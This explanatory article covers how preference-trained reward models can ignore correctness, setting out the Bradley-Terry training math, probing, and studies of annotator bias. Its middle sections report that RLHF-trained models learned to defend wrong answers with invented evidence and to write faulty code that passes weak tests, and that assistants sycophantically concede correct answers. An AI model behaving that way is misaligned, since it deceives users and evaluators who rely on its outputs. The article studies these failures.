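# Why reward models trained on preferences can ignore correctness that they encode

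## How a reward model turns an answer into a score

A reward model is a language model adapted to score an answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another AI system has picked the better one, so that the preferred answer gets the higher score. Other training procedures then treat the score as a measure of the answer's quality, which for many questions depends largely on whether the answer is true.

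Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" It gives 1.2 to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" and 2.0 to "The capital of Australia is **Sydney**, the country's largest city and its centre of business and culture." The higher-scoring answer is wrong, but it is fluent and confident and has its key word in bold, while the correct answer is plain and hedged.

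These two scores are invented, but *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of mistake in a real reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A sentence that correctly presents Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false, but it still scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66. The hedge in the Canberra answer comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which adds it to right and wrong answers to measure how reward models' scores change.

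Here, an answer is correct if it is true or solves the problem according to a check that does not depend on anyone's preference, such as an atlas or a set of software tests. A style feature is a property of how an answer is written (its length, confidence, fluency or formatting) that can vary while correctness stays fixed. For example, removing the hedge from the Canberra answer or adding one to the Sydney answer would not change whether either is true.

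The wrong ranking is puzzling because the training text of the language model inside the reward model very probably named the capital of Australia many times. Whether that knowledge affects the score depends on how the reward model computes the score from the text.

### From text to a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary language model, a last layer converts the final hidden state into one value for each token in the vocabulary, which often contains tens of thousands of tokens. These values determine how likely each token is to come next. In pretraining, the model learns to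 make these predictions on a large amount of text. Accurate prediction depends on grammar and tone, and often on facts, so pretraining leaves traces of all of these in the hidden states.

To build a reward model, developers remove the word-predicting layer and put a single weight vector in its place. The result is the formula

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the top layer's hidden state at the last token of the answer, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. Together, w and b form the reward head, also called the readout. The network below it is the backbone.

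These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and only the last token's state can reflect the complete answer. In the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, developers apply the training loss to the output at that token, usually an end-of-sequence marker, and discard the outputs at all the others. Anything the backbone has computed about the Sydney answer can therefore affect the score only through that token's hidden state, which is a single vector, and the head only takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

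*CRISP* (2026), which scores answers for cultural propriety, builds its reward models in a typical way. It starts from two pretrained Qwen3 models, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, adds a linear head with random initial weights to each, and trains the backbone and head together. Because the head's weights start out random, training has to connect the score to Canberra or to bold type, whatever the backbone already encodes.

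Reward model designs vary. In *OR Else* (2026), the backbone stays frozen and the head is a small neural network with one hidden layer. ArmoRM, the other model in Nadaf's study, produces 19 separate scores and mixes them according to the prompt. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes that the plain linear head is still widely used. With this head, the difference between two answers' scores is proportional to how far apart their hidden states are along the direction of w. Differences perpendicular to w don't affect the score.

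### The Bradley-Terry loss

The training data are preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the one a judge preferred. The judge is usually a human annotator or a language model given careful instructions.

To learn scores from such labels, developers borrow a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace how it came to be applied to language models. Each answer counts as a player with a strength r, and the chance that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer 1 is the one that the judge preferred, the loss on the pair is

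$$-\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's, and grows without limit as it falls below. With scores of 1.2 for Canberra and 2.0 for Sydney, the model gives a 31 percent chance that a judge prefers the Canberra answer. If the label favours Canberra, the loss is 1.17, and training raises Canberra's score relative to Sydney's. If a hurried annotator preferred the Sydney answer, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the existing gap. Because the loss depends only on the two scores and the label, and has no term for truth, training moves w towards whatever separates preferred from rejected answers in the training pairs.

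The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Both scores include the same b, so it cancels, and adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Anything that depends only on the prompt also cancels, as long as both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt. However, developers often use a reward model to score a single answer, even though it was trained entirely on pairs.

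### What the scores are for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can also sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score ("best-of-N" sampling), or use the scores to filter training data. A reward model that ranks Sydney above Canberra as Australia's capital does damage in each case. For example, RLHF would train the language model to give wrong answers confidently, and best-of-N sampling would give the user a wrong answer even though one of the samples was right.

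As of 2026, scalar reward models are one of several ways to score an answer. When a program can check the answer, many developers base the reward on the result of that check instead. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of an open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code. For tasks without a checkable answer, it describes a generative reward model, a language model that judges a response against a fixed reference. The judge in the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) reasons in text before it gives a score. The most recent addition is rubrics, which split quality into separate criteria for such a judge to assess. Each of these methods has problems. *RubricBench* (2026) warns that judges that reason in text can invent a critique to fit a biased verdict, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric scores depend heavily on the quality of the verifier.

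Scalar reward models are still used for tasks where nobody can write a program to check the answer. Open-ended helpfulness is the usual example, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, accepts learned reward models there despite their drawbacks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses verifiable tasks for its reasoning and coding stages, then finishes with RLHF against a scalar Bradley-Terry model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. *Rufus-Air* describes such scores as unbounded and noisy, and adds a penalty for excessive length.

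### What a probe can find

A reward model outputs only a score, so researchers use probes to find out what its hidden states contain. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from those states. To probe for correctness, researchers collect answers and independently check whether each one is correct. They run the answers through the reward model with its weights fixed and record the hidden state of each. Then they train the probe on some of these states, labeled "correct" or "incorrect", and test it on the rest.

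Some probes need almost no fitting. Fein and colleagues average the hidden states of answers that have a property and of answers that lack it, then use the difference between the two averages as the property's direction. For hedging, they compare answers like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" and "The answer is Canberra" across many questions.

A linear probe has the same form as the reward head. It outputs v·h + c, where v is a weight vector and c is a constant. When the probe takes its input from the top layer at the last token, the two differ only in their weights, because the probe learned from correctness labels and the reward head from preferences. If the probe succeeds there, some weight vector could have sorted those test answers by correctness, though the probe may rely on something that only correlates with correctness in those questions.

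Pairwise accuracy, one of two measures of success, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50 percent. Only the order of the scores matters, so in the Schrödinger's cat example, 4.48 against 4.47 is as much a success as 10 against 1 would be. Depending on the test, the right answer may be the one a judge preferred or the one that passed an independent check, and in the running example those could be different answers.

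The other measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a higher output from the probe than a randomly drawn incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means that one threshold separates the two groups completely. The two answers usually come from different questions, so AUC also depends on how scores compare across questions, which pairwise accuracy ignores. If a score always ranks the correct answer first within each question, but its average varies from question to question, its pairwise accuracy is 100 percent and its AUC can be much lower.

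A reward model encodes information if a probe can recover it from the hidden states. It uses that information if changing it in the hidden states changes the score. A model can encode information without using it. At the top layer, for example, the hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the head responds only to changes along one direction, w. If true and false answers differ along a direction at right angles to w, a probe can tell them apart perfectly, but moving the hidden state from false to true along that direction doesn't change the score r.

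The geometry is less helpful in earlier layers, because later layers can transform or discard the information there. Nadaf's library therefore separately measures how much a component of the network adds to the score along w, and how much the score changes when a researcher swaps that component's activity between the preferred and the rejected answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that write answers. It tests whether a direction in the hidden states reveals a bias on new data, and separately tests whether subtracting that direction changes which answer the model selects.

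### Two explanations for the wrong ranking

According to the readout explanation, the hidden states encode correctness well enough for the head to use, but the head fails to use it. Preference training has fitted the head's weights, w, to fluency, confidence and formatting, so the Sydney answer scores higher than a true one even though the hidden states distinguish the two.

According to the weak-encoding explanation, the information about correctness in the hidden states is too faint, noisy or narrow for any head to use reliably. For example, a probe may do well on the capitals of famous countries but fail on the questions that a reward model has to judge. In that case, even a better head would have little information about correctness to use.

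If the fault does lie in the head, correctness may be either ignored or outweighed. A toy version with two numbers in place of 4,096 shows the difference. The first number is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and the second is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a hedged, plain one. The Canberra answer is then (1, 0) and the Sydney answer (0, 1). A head with weights (0, 0.8) and a bias of 1.2 gives them scores of 1.2 and 2.0. This head ignores correctness, giving it no weight (in a real model, almost none). A head with weights (0.4, 1.2) and a bias of 0.8 gives the same scores, but here correctness has some weight and is outweighed by polish.

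The answers in the running example differ in both truth and polish, so distinguishing these two heads requires a pair with matched style. Given "The answer is Canberra" and "The answer is Sydney", the head that ignores correctness scores them equally, while the other scores Canberra 0.4 higher. A reward model with the second head can pass every test in which the answers are equally polished and still rank the confident Sydney answer first in the running example.

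## How much comparison labels reward correctness

A reward model that prefers the confident Sydney answer to the Canberra one would be reflecting its annotators' choices if they often chose Sydney. If they almost always chose Canberra, it would have learned a preference that its labels did not contain.

Researchers estimate what annotators reward by regression. For each preference pair they measure how the two answers differ on a list of features, such as length, bold type or truthfulness. They then look for the weights that best predict the choices:

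$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \, \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is the difference between the two answers on feature i, and αᵢ is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a short list of named features in place of the hidden state. The weights describe associations, which may not be causal, but a reward model can learn from an association whether or not it is causal.

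Some studies report these weights as changes in odds, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Raising even odds by 10 percent increases the chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent.

### Truth and agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used both truthfulness and style in one regression to predict which of two answers people preferred. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 percent, so the 23 features capture most of what is predictable in these labels.

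All else equal, a truthful answer was more likely to win the comparison, and so was an answer that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, though its rank varied with the details of the analysis. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

The regression weight on truthfulness may be inaccurate because GPT-4 judged truthfulness from the text, without an independent check. If GPT-4 simply missed some errors, that would usually pull the estimated weight towards zero. But if the same confident phrasing misled both GPT-4 and the annotators, the weight would include some of the effect of that confidence.

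In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues compared responses that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written responses that confirmed it. People and preference models both tended to prefer the truthful response, but neither did so reliably.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the earlier claim about agreement. It re-examines three human datasets, including HH-RLHF, with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses are somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs are tied, the effect size differs between datasets, and the largest margins often occur where agreeing with the user is appropriate. For example, a response that agrees with a user who says Canberra is the capital of Australia is also correct.

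### Formatting, length and directness

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learned the features from the data. They represented each answer as a vector of numbers and took the difference between the two vectors in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each difference using only a few of 32 learned features. A language model described each feature, and the researchers used a regression that controlled for length to estimate how much each one changed the predicted win rate.

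Across seven datasets, annotators consistently favoured direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 percentage points in Community Alignment, a dataset of value-related conversations.

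The effect of hedging depended on the dataset. In HH-RLHF, answers lost 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly, and on Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers gained 8. In PRISM, where people talked with models about contested subjects such as abortion and religion, answers lost 8 points for asserting definitive opinions. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF could therefore learn to penalize any uncertainty, including the kind that an honest answer needs.

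*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Its fullest regression, on the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, included formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and the identity of the 116 competing models. An advantage of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 11.0 percent for bold type, 8.3 percent for length and 16.8 percent for variety of vocabulary. In an otherwise even contest, these correspond to win rates of 52.6, 52.0 and 53.9 percent.

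Without the control for model identity, the figures for bold type and vocabulary rise to 29.1 and 32.3 percent, because the models that win more also tend to write this way. The larger figures are more relevant to a reward model. Its input doesn't include which model wrote an answer, so it can also use bold type as a clue to authorship.

Formatting might be a useful clue to quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the arena's ranking of models with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation was 0.753 before they adjusted for formatting and 0.741 after. The correlation fell slightly on all seven benchmarks, though no difference was statistically clear. The adjustment may therefore have removed some real information about quality along with any bias. The high correlations also suggest that votes added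 up over many conversations favour more capable models.

Neither regression includes a measure of correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, partly because they thought correctness might dominate the labels there. So their figures for hedging and formatting come from conversations where correctness was mostly not at issue, and may overstate how much those features affect the labels on a question like what the capital of Australia is.

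### Errors that annotators cannot see

Annotators can penalize an error only if they notice it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, and another group to rate the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. They regressed the ratings on the errors and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

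This could mean that raters care little about facts, or that they miss the errors. The crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also marked more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong prompt, although they had instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression apparently affected how they judged facts.

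A second experiment tested whether tone hides errors. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, and checked a subset of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate. Excluding refusals, the percentages of outputs marked as containing a factual error were as follows.

| Tone of the output | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
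| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by error rate in the opposite order to the researchers. They reported errors in cautious outputs at a little over half the researchers' rate, and in assertive outputs at about a tenth of the researchers' rate. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked 300 outputs across five writing styles and knew what they were looking for. Cautious outputs were also shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, this evidence suggests that an annotator who wants the truth could reward assertiveness, because errors are harder to see in assertive text.

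*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people can check answers under time pressure. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In the other, they had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements.

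Before any reinforcement learning, evaluators misjudged 41 to 43 percent of the reading answers, where guessing would give 50, and 31.3 percent of the programs. An evaluator's approval of a program correlated more with another evaluator's approval (0.63) than with the program's actual correctness (0.49). This is partly because evaluators tested the programs so little. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark used about 34.

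The researchers then trained the models with RLHF. For reading, they used two reward models, one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and the other to human judgements of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they replaced the reward model with a rule that imitated the evaluators by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. Human approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points on reading and by 14.3 on programming, while correctness barely improved. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the other.

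After training, models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Many developers collect new preference labels between rounds of training, and labels on outputs like these would probably contain less information about correctness than the first set. However, these evaluators judged one output at a time, and an error might be easier to spot when a right and a wrong answer are side by side.

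### Pairs in which both answers are right or both wrong

Even a perfect annotator cannot reward correctness when the two answers are equally correct. If the answers in every pair either both have a property or both lack it, the labels cannot show whether people prefer that property. Movva and colleagues call the features that do vary within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences".

How often two answers differ in correctness depends on how developers produce them. Suppose they sample both independently from one model, which answers a given question correctly with probability p. The chance that exactly one answer is right is

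$$2p(1-p)$$

The probability that a pair differs in correctness peaks at 50 percent when p is 0.5, and falls to 18 percent when p is 0.9 and 4 percent when p is 0.98. A modern model asked for the capital of Australia would almost never produce the pair in the running example. Even a model with an average accuracy of 50 percent produces no pairs that differ in correctness if it always gets half of its questions right and always gets the other half wrong. Sampling from two models of different strength helps on the questions where one succeeds and the other fails.

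Style varies much more readily than correctness. Movva and colleagues found that the standard way to generate pairs, sampling repeatedly with high randomness, mostly produces differences in style, tone and willingness to answer. Some requests, such as "help me plan a quiet weekend", may also have no correct answer.

Pairs that tie on correctness reduce the share of the data that is about correctness, though they don't lower the weight αᵢ that annotators give it in the remaining pairs. Take 1,000 pairs from a model that is right 90 percent of the time on every question. About 180 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. If annotators pick the right one 60 percent of the time, 108 labels favour the right answer and 72 favour the wrong one, a margin of 36. Now suppose that one answer is more polished in 800 of the pairs, and that annotators pick it 55 percent of the time. That gives 440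 labels for the more polished answer and 360 against, a margin of 80. Annotators in this invented dataset respond more strongly to correctness than to polish, but polish has the larger margin because it differs in more pairs, and the training loss sums over all 1,000.

### Labels from language models

A language model used as a judge can label far more pairs than people can. But on hard questions, unless it can run the program or look up the fact, it must judge correctness from the text alone, as human annotators do, and any biases it has can affect its labels.

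Length is the best documented of these. The regression in the Compar:IA study is based on one that Dubois and colleagues designed in 2024 to remove the effect of length from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. Zilinskas and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the position and verbosity of answers affect human evaluators, language models and reward models differently. A developer therefore can't assume that AI labels have the same biases as human labels, or that mixing the two will cancel those biases.

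An AI judge may also favor answers that agree with the user, because it often sees the whole conversation before it labels a pair, and the conversation may include the user's opinion. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on math solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants commented more positively when the user claimed to like the text and more negatively when the user claimed to dislike it, although the text was the same. They also gave way when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. These models date from 2023 and were not choosing between two answers, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in a current judge.

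Relying on one judge also removes some useful disagreement. In Community Alignment, annotators on average strongly disliked paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of them preferred paragraphs to lists. When many people label the data, such differences partly offset each other. A single judge applies the same taste to every pair, which makes that taste easier for a reward model to learn.

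### Filtering and relabelling

Developers can try to correct the labels before training, as Movva and colleagues did for safety. LMArena's users tended to vote against refusals, even when the other answer was harmful. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where chance is 25 percent. Performance on the other parts of the test, including math, did not drop. LMArena's two releases contain about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, so changing a small share of the labels had a large effect.

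Doing the same for correctness requires a way to find the pairs in which the wrong answer was preferred. Refusals are easy to recognize from the text, but Movva and colleagues doubt that the text vectors they used encode correctness. An answer key or a set of software tests could identify these pairs, but those exist mainly for tasks where a reward model is least needed.

Other filters select pairs on which voters agree. For the Reddit data, Movva and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. They based this rule on advice from the dataset's creators. It removes close calls and accidental votes, but it would keep a confidently stated error if most readers believed it.

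Giving annotators more time could also help. The reading task's answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so careful readers can establish the right answer. The second reward model in the study by Wen and colleagues also learned from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, but RLHF against it still made wrong answers more convincing. The extra time may still have helped, since the fault may lie in how the reward model generalized from its labels.

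### How the weights compare

The only direct comparison of truthfulness and style here is the regression on HH-RLHF. In it, truthfulness raises an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, in the same range as agreement with the user, so a truthful answer would beat an otherwise equal untruthful one up to about 56 percent of the time. In the Compar:IA votes, an answer one standard deviation ahead in bold type, length and vocabulary together would win about 58 percent of the time, if the three effects simply combine. The two figures come from different people, languages and years, and a standard deviation of bold type is not comparable to the difference between true and false. But they make it plausible that a few ordinary advantages in style can offset the advantage of being truthful in general conversation.

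Where annotators can't check the answer, the weight on correctness could be close to zero. The assertive outputs in the study by Hosking and colleagues are nearly such a case, since crowdworkers reported only about a tenth of the error rate that the researchers found. Where errors are easy to see, correctness could outweigh any style feature. Movva and colleagues suspected this when they removed math and coding questions, but they did not measure it. Evaluators who could run programs did noticeably better than those who had to search a long passage.

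Human labels therefore mostly support a reward model like the toy head in which correctness is outweighed. They give little reason to expect one that ignores correctness, except on questions where annotators could not check the answers. Reward models may also rely on style more than their labels justify. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that models trained on PRISM and Community Alignment apply simple cues such as length and compliance too broadly to new pairs.

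## How Bradley-Terry training sets the weights of the reward head

The reward head's weight on correctness may differ from the weight annotators give it, because the head's weights also depend on the training process and on how the hidden states represent each feature. Training is easiest to follow when the backbone is frozen, so that each answer has a fixed hidden state and only w changes. Most developers also train the backbone, which adds other effects.

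### Logistic regression on differences

For one preference pair, let d be the preferred answer's hidden state minus the rejected answer's. The difference between the two scores is w·d, so the loss on the pair is −log σ(w·d). This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Here the inputs are the entries of d, and there is no intercept (constant term).

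Sun and colleagues recount that in 1973 Springall proposed modeling a competitor's strength as a weighted sum of measured characteristics. This turns the Bradley-Terry model into logistic regression on the difference between two competitors' characteristics. Because training estimates one set of weights shared by all answers, rather than a separate strength for each answer, a method built for teams that meet many times can work on answers that judges compare only once.

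Averaged over the training pairs, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_w L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-w \cdot d)\, d\big]$$

For each pair, gradient descent adds a small multiple of d to w. The multiple is proportional to σ(−w·d), the probability that the current head gives to the opposite of the label. This factor is 0.5 for every pair when w is zero. It is about 0.05 when the head scores the preferred answer 3 points higher than the other answer, and about 0.95 when the head scores it 3 points lower.

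In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the right answer won by a margin of 36 labels and the more polished one by 80. The toy hidden state has one number for correctness and one for polish. If both weights start at zero, the first training step changes them in proportion to 0.018 for correctness and 0.040 for polish, so the weight on polish grows more than twice as fast. But if the two effects simply add, the weights that minimize the loss are the log odds of annotators choosing the right answer (60 percent) and the more polished one (55 percent), which are about 0.41 and 0.20. Stopping training early would therefore leave the head with more weight on polish than on correctness, an order that training to the end would correct.

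Correctness can still end up with a small weight if the labels don't favor correct responses, if other features are easier to learn, or if the hidden state encodes correctness with too much noise.

### Labels that leave correctness out

Suppose the hidden state contains exactly the features that annotators respond to, without noise, and that the chance of preferring answer 1 is σ(α·φ), where φ lists the feature differences and α the annotators' weights. Presenting each pair in random order, with y = 1 if annotators preferred answer 1 and y = 0 otherwise, gives the same gradient in another form:

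$$\nabla_w L = \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(w \cdot \varphi) - y)\,\varphi\big]$$

Among pairs with the same φ, the average of y is σ(α·φ), so the gradient is zero when w = α. The loss is convex, so this is its only minimum as long as no feature is a linear combination of the others. With enough data and training, the head therefore learns the annotators' weights. If the annotators give correctness no weight, the head learns a weight of zero for it, even when the hidden state encodes it clearly.

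Under these conditions, correlation between features doesn't change the final weights. If polished answers are usually also correct, the regression can still separate the two effects by using pairs in which the more polished answer isn't the more correct one. Pairs that tie on correctness don't change the final weight on correctness either, though they slow its growth, as in the invented dataset.

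Sun and colleagues prove a more general result for heads that are small neural networks. If the reward function is smooth enough and the network fits the data almost as well as possible, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true probabilities of annotators' choices as the number of comparisons grows. The account of annotators behind the model assumes that each answer has a fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers is centred on zero. A bias that all annotators share doesn't average out to zero, so it has to be part of the utility. If nearly everyone overlooks errors in assertive text, the ideal fit rewards assertiveness.

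With labels like the human ones described earlier, such a head would usually outweigh correctness rather than ignore it.

### Labelers with limited attention

Real annotators don't apply one fixed set of weights to every pair, because some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a choice as

$$\ell = m\,\Delta + k$$

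Here Δ is the difference in value that the labeler would find after full consideration, m is the attention that this comparison gets, and k is a default, such as a bias towards a familiar format. An even split of votes can mean that two answers are about equally good (Δ is near zero) or that one is much better and hardly anyone noticed (m is near zero). The labels alone can't distinguish these cases. The number of labels needed to establish which answer is better is roughly proportional to 1/m², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

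When attention, m, is the same for every pair and the default is a bonus attached to each answer, Bradley-Terry scores fit the choices perfectly. The fitted score is m times the answer's real value, plus its bonus. If bold type earns such a bonus, the reward model learns that bonus as if it were value, and the quality of the fit would not reveal the mistake.

When labelers' attention varies between pairs, Bradley-Terry training can rank a worse answer above a better one, even if most labelers choose the better answer in every pair. In one version of Xing's example, answers A, B and C have real values of 2, 1 and 0. 60 percent of labelers prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 88 percent prefer B to C, where the difference is easy to see. No set of scores can match all three figures. The log odds of A over B are 0.4 and those of B over C are 2, so those of A over C would have to be 2.4,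 but they are only 0.4. If the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B scores higher than A because more labelers preferred B to C than preferred A to C.

Judges normally compare each answer only once, so in a reward model this conflict would arise between kinds of answers that share features. For example, fluent answers with a subtle mistake might win easily against incoherent ones, while correct answers win narrowly against both. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix the ranking. Xing proves that the choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults.

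How often this happens is uncertain. Xing tested 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. Inconsistency of the kind in the example made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5 percent that sampling noise alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). So no single score per model fits these votes exactly. But the misfit is only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and it is not significant (p = 0.06) when ties count as half a win for each side. Pooling different prompts and voters could also produce it, even if every voter paid full attention. The reversal is a real possibility, but there is better evidence for the simpler effects, in which hidden errors lower the weight on correctness and shared defaults raise the weight on style.

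### Competition from easier features

Now suppose that annotators always prefer the correct answer, and that the hidden state encodes correctness without error but at a small scale. Its first entry is 0.1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while its second is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one. Each pair changes a weight in proportion to the matching entry of d, so the weight on correctness grows a tenth as fast as it would at full scale. The score then multiplies that weight by 0.1, so the contribution of correctness grows a hundredth as fast, as if its learning rate were 100 times smaller than that of polish.

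This handicap can disappear if the labels contain some disagreement that no feature explains. The loss then has a single minimum, where the weight on correctness is ten times larger to make up for the smaller entry. Similarly, in the experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), a feature's scale had relatively little effect on how much linear models relied on it, and it had no effect in the paper's theoretical analysis of linear networks.

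A feature's scale matters if training stops before the minimum of the loss, or if developers use weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. A feature at a tenth of the scale needs ten times the weight to contribute as much to the score, so it incurs a hundred times the penalty.

A third exception arises when some w ranks every training pair as labeled. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, such a w almost always exists for a few thousand pairs, whatever their labels. The loss then has no minimum, because lengthening such a w always reduces it further. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) uses an earlier theorem to show that under gradient descent w keeps growing, and its direction approaches the one that, for a given length of w, makes the smallest score gap between preferred and rejected answers as large as possible. If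 the preferred answer is always both correct and polished, every d is (0.1, 1) and w points in the direction (0.1, 1). Correctness then contributes 1% as much as polish to the score gap, however long training lasts.

If the training data also includes pairs in which a plain correct answer beats a polished wrong one, ranking by polish no longer gets every pair right, but ranking by correctness does. The widest-margin direction, which the weights approach in the limit, then puts all the weight on correctness. Training approaches this direction slowly because the weight on correctness still grows at a hundredth of the speed of the weight on polish.

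### Gradient starvation

The factor σ(−w·d) also slows the learning of correctness. Once polish gives most preferred answers a higher score, the factor shrinks the gradient from those pairs, so correctness loses most of the gradient it could have had from them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how the most frequent features in a dataset slow the learning of rarer ones.

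In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy (the family of losses that includes Bradley-Terry) for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network that behaves almost linearly. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to separate two curved groups of points. When they shifted the groups just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network learned to use the points' horizontal position and ignored their vertical position. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns the network's final response, and that Pezeshki and colleagues don't explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

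Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, reported an extreme form of the bias toward easy features. Their networks relied only on the simplest feature in the data, even when more complex features predicted the labels equally well. Gradient starvation could help explain such results, since a feature that is already sufficient leaves little gradient for the rest.

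How much starvation a reward head suffers depends on how well style alone predicts the labels. Suppose polish matches the label in a share p of pairs and the head has already fitted it. Its weight is then the log odds of p. The factor is 1 − p in the pairs where polish matches the label and p in the others, so its average is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

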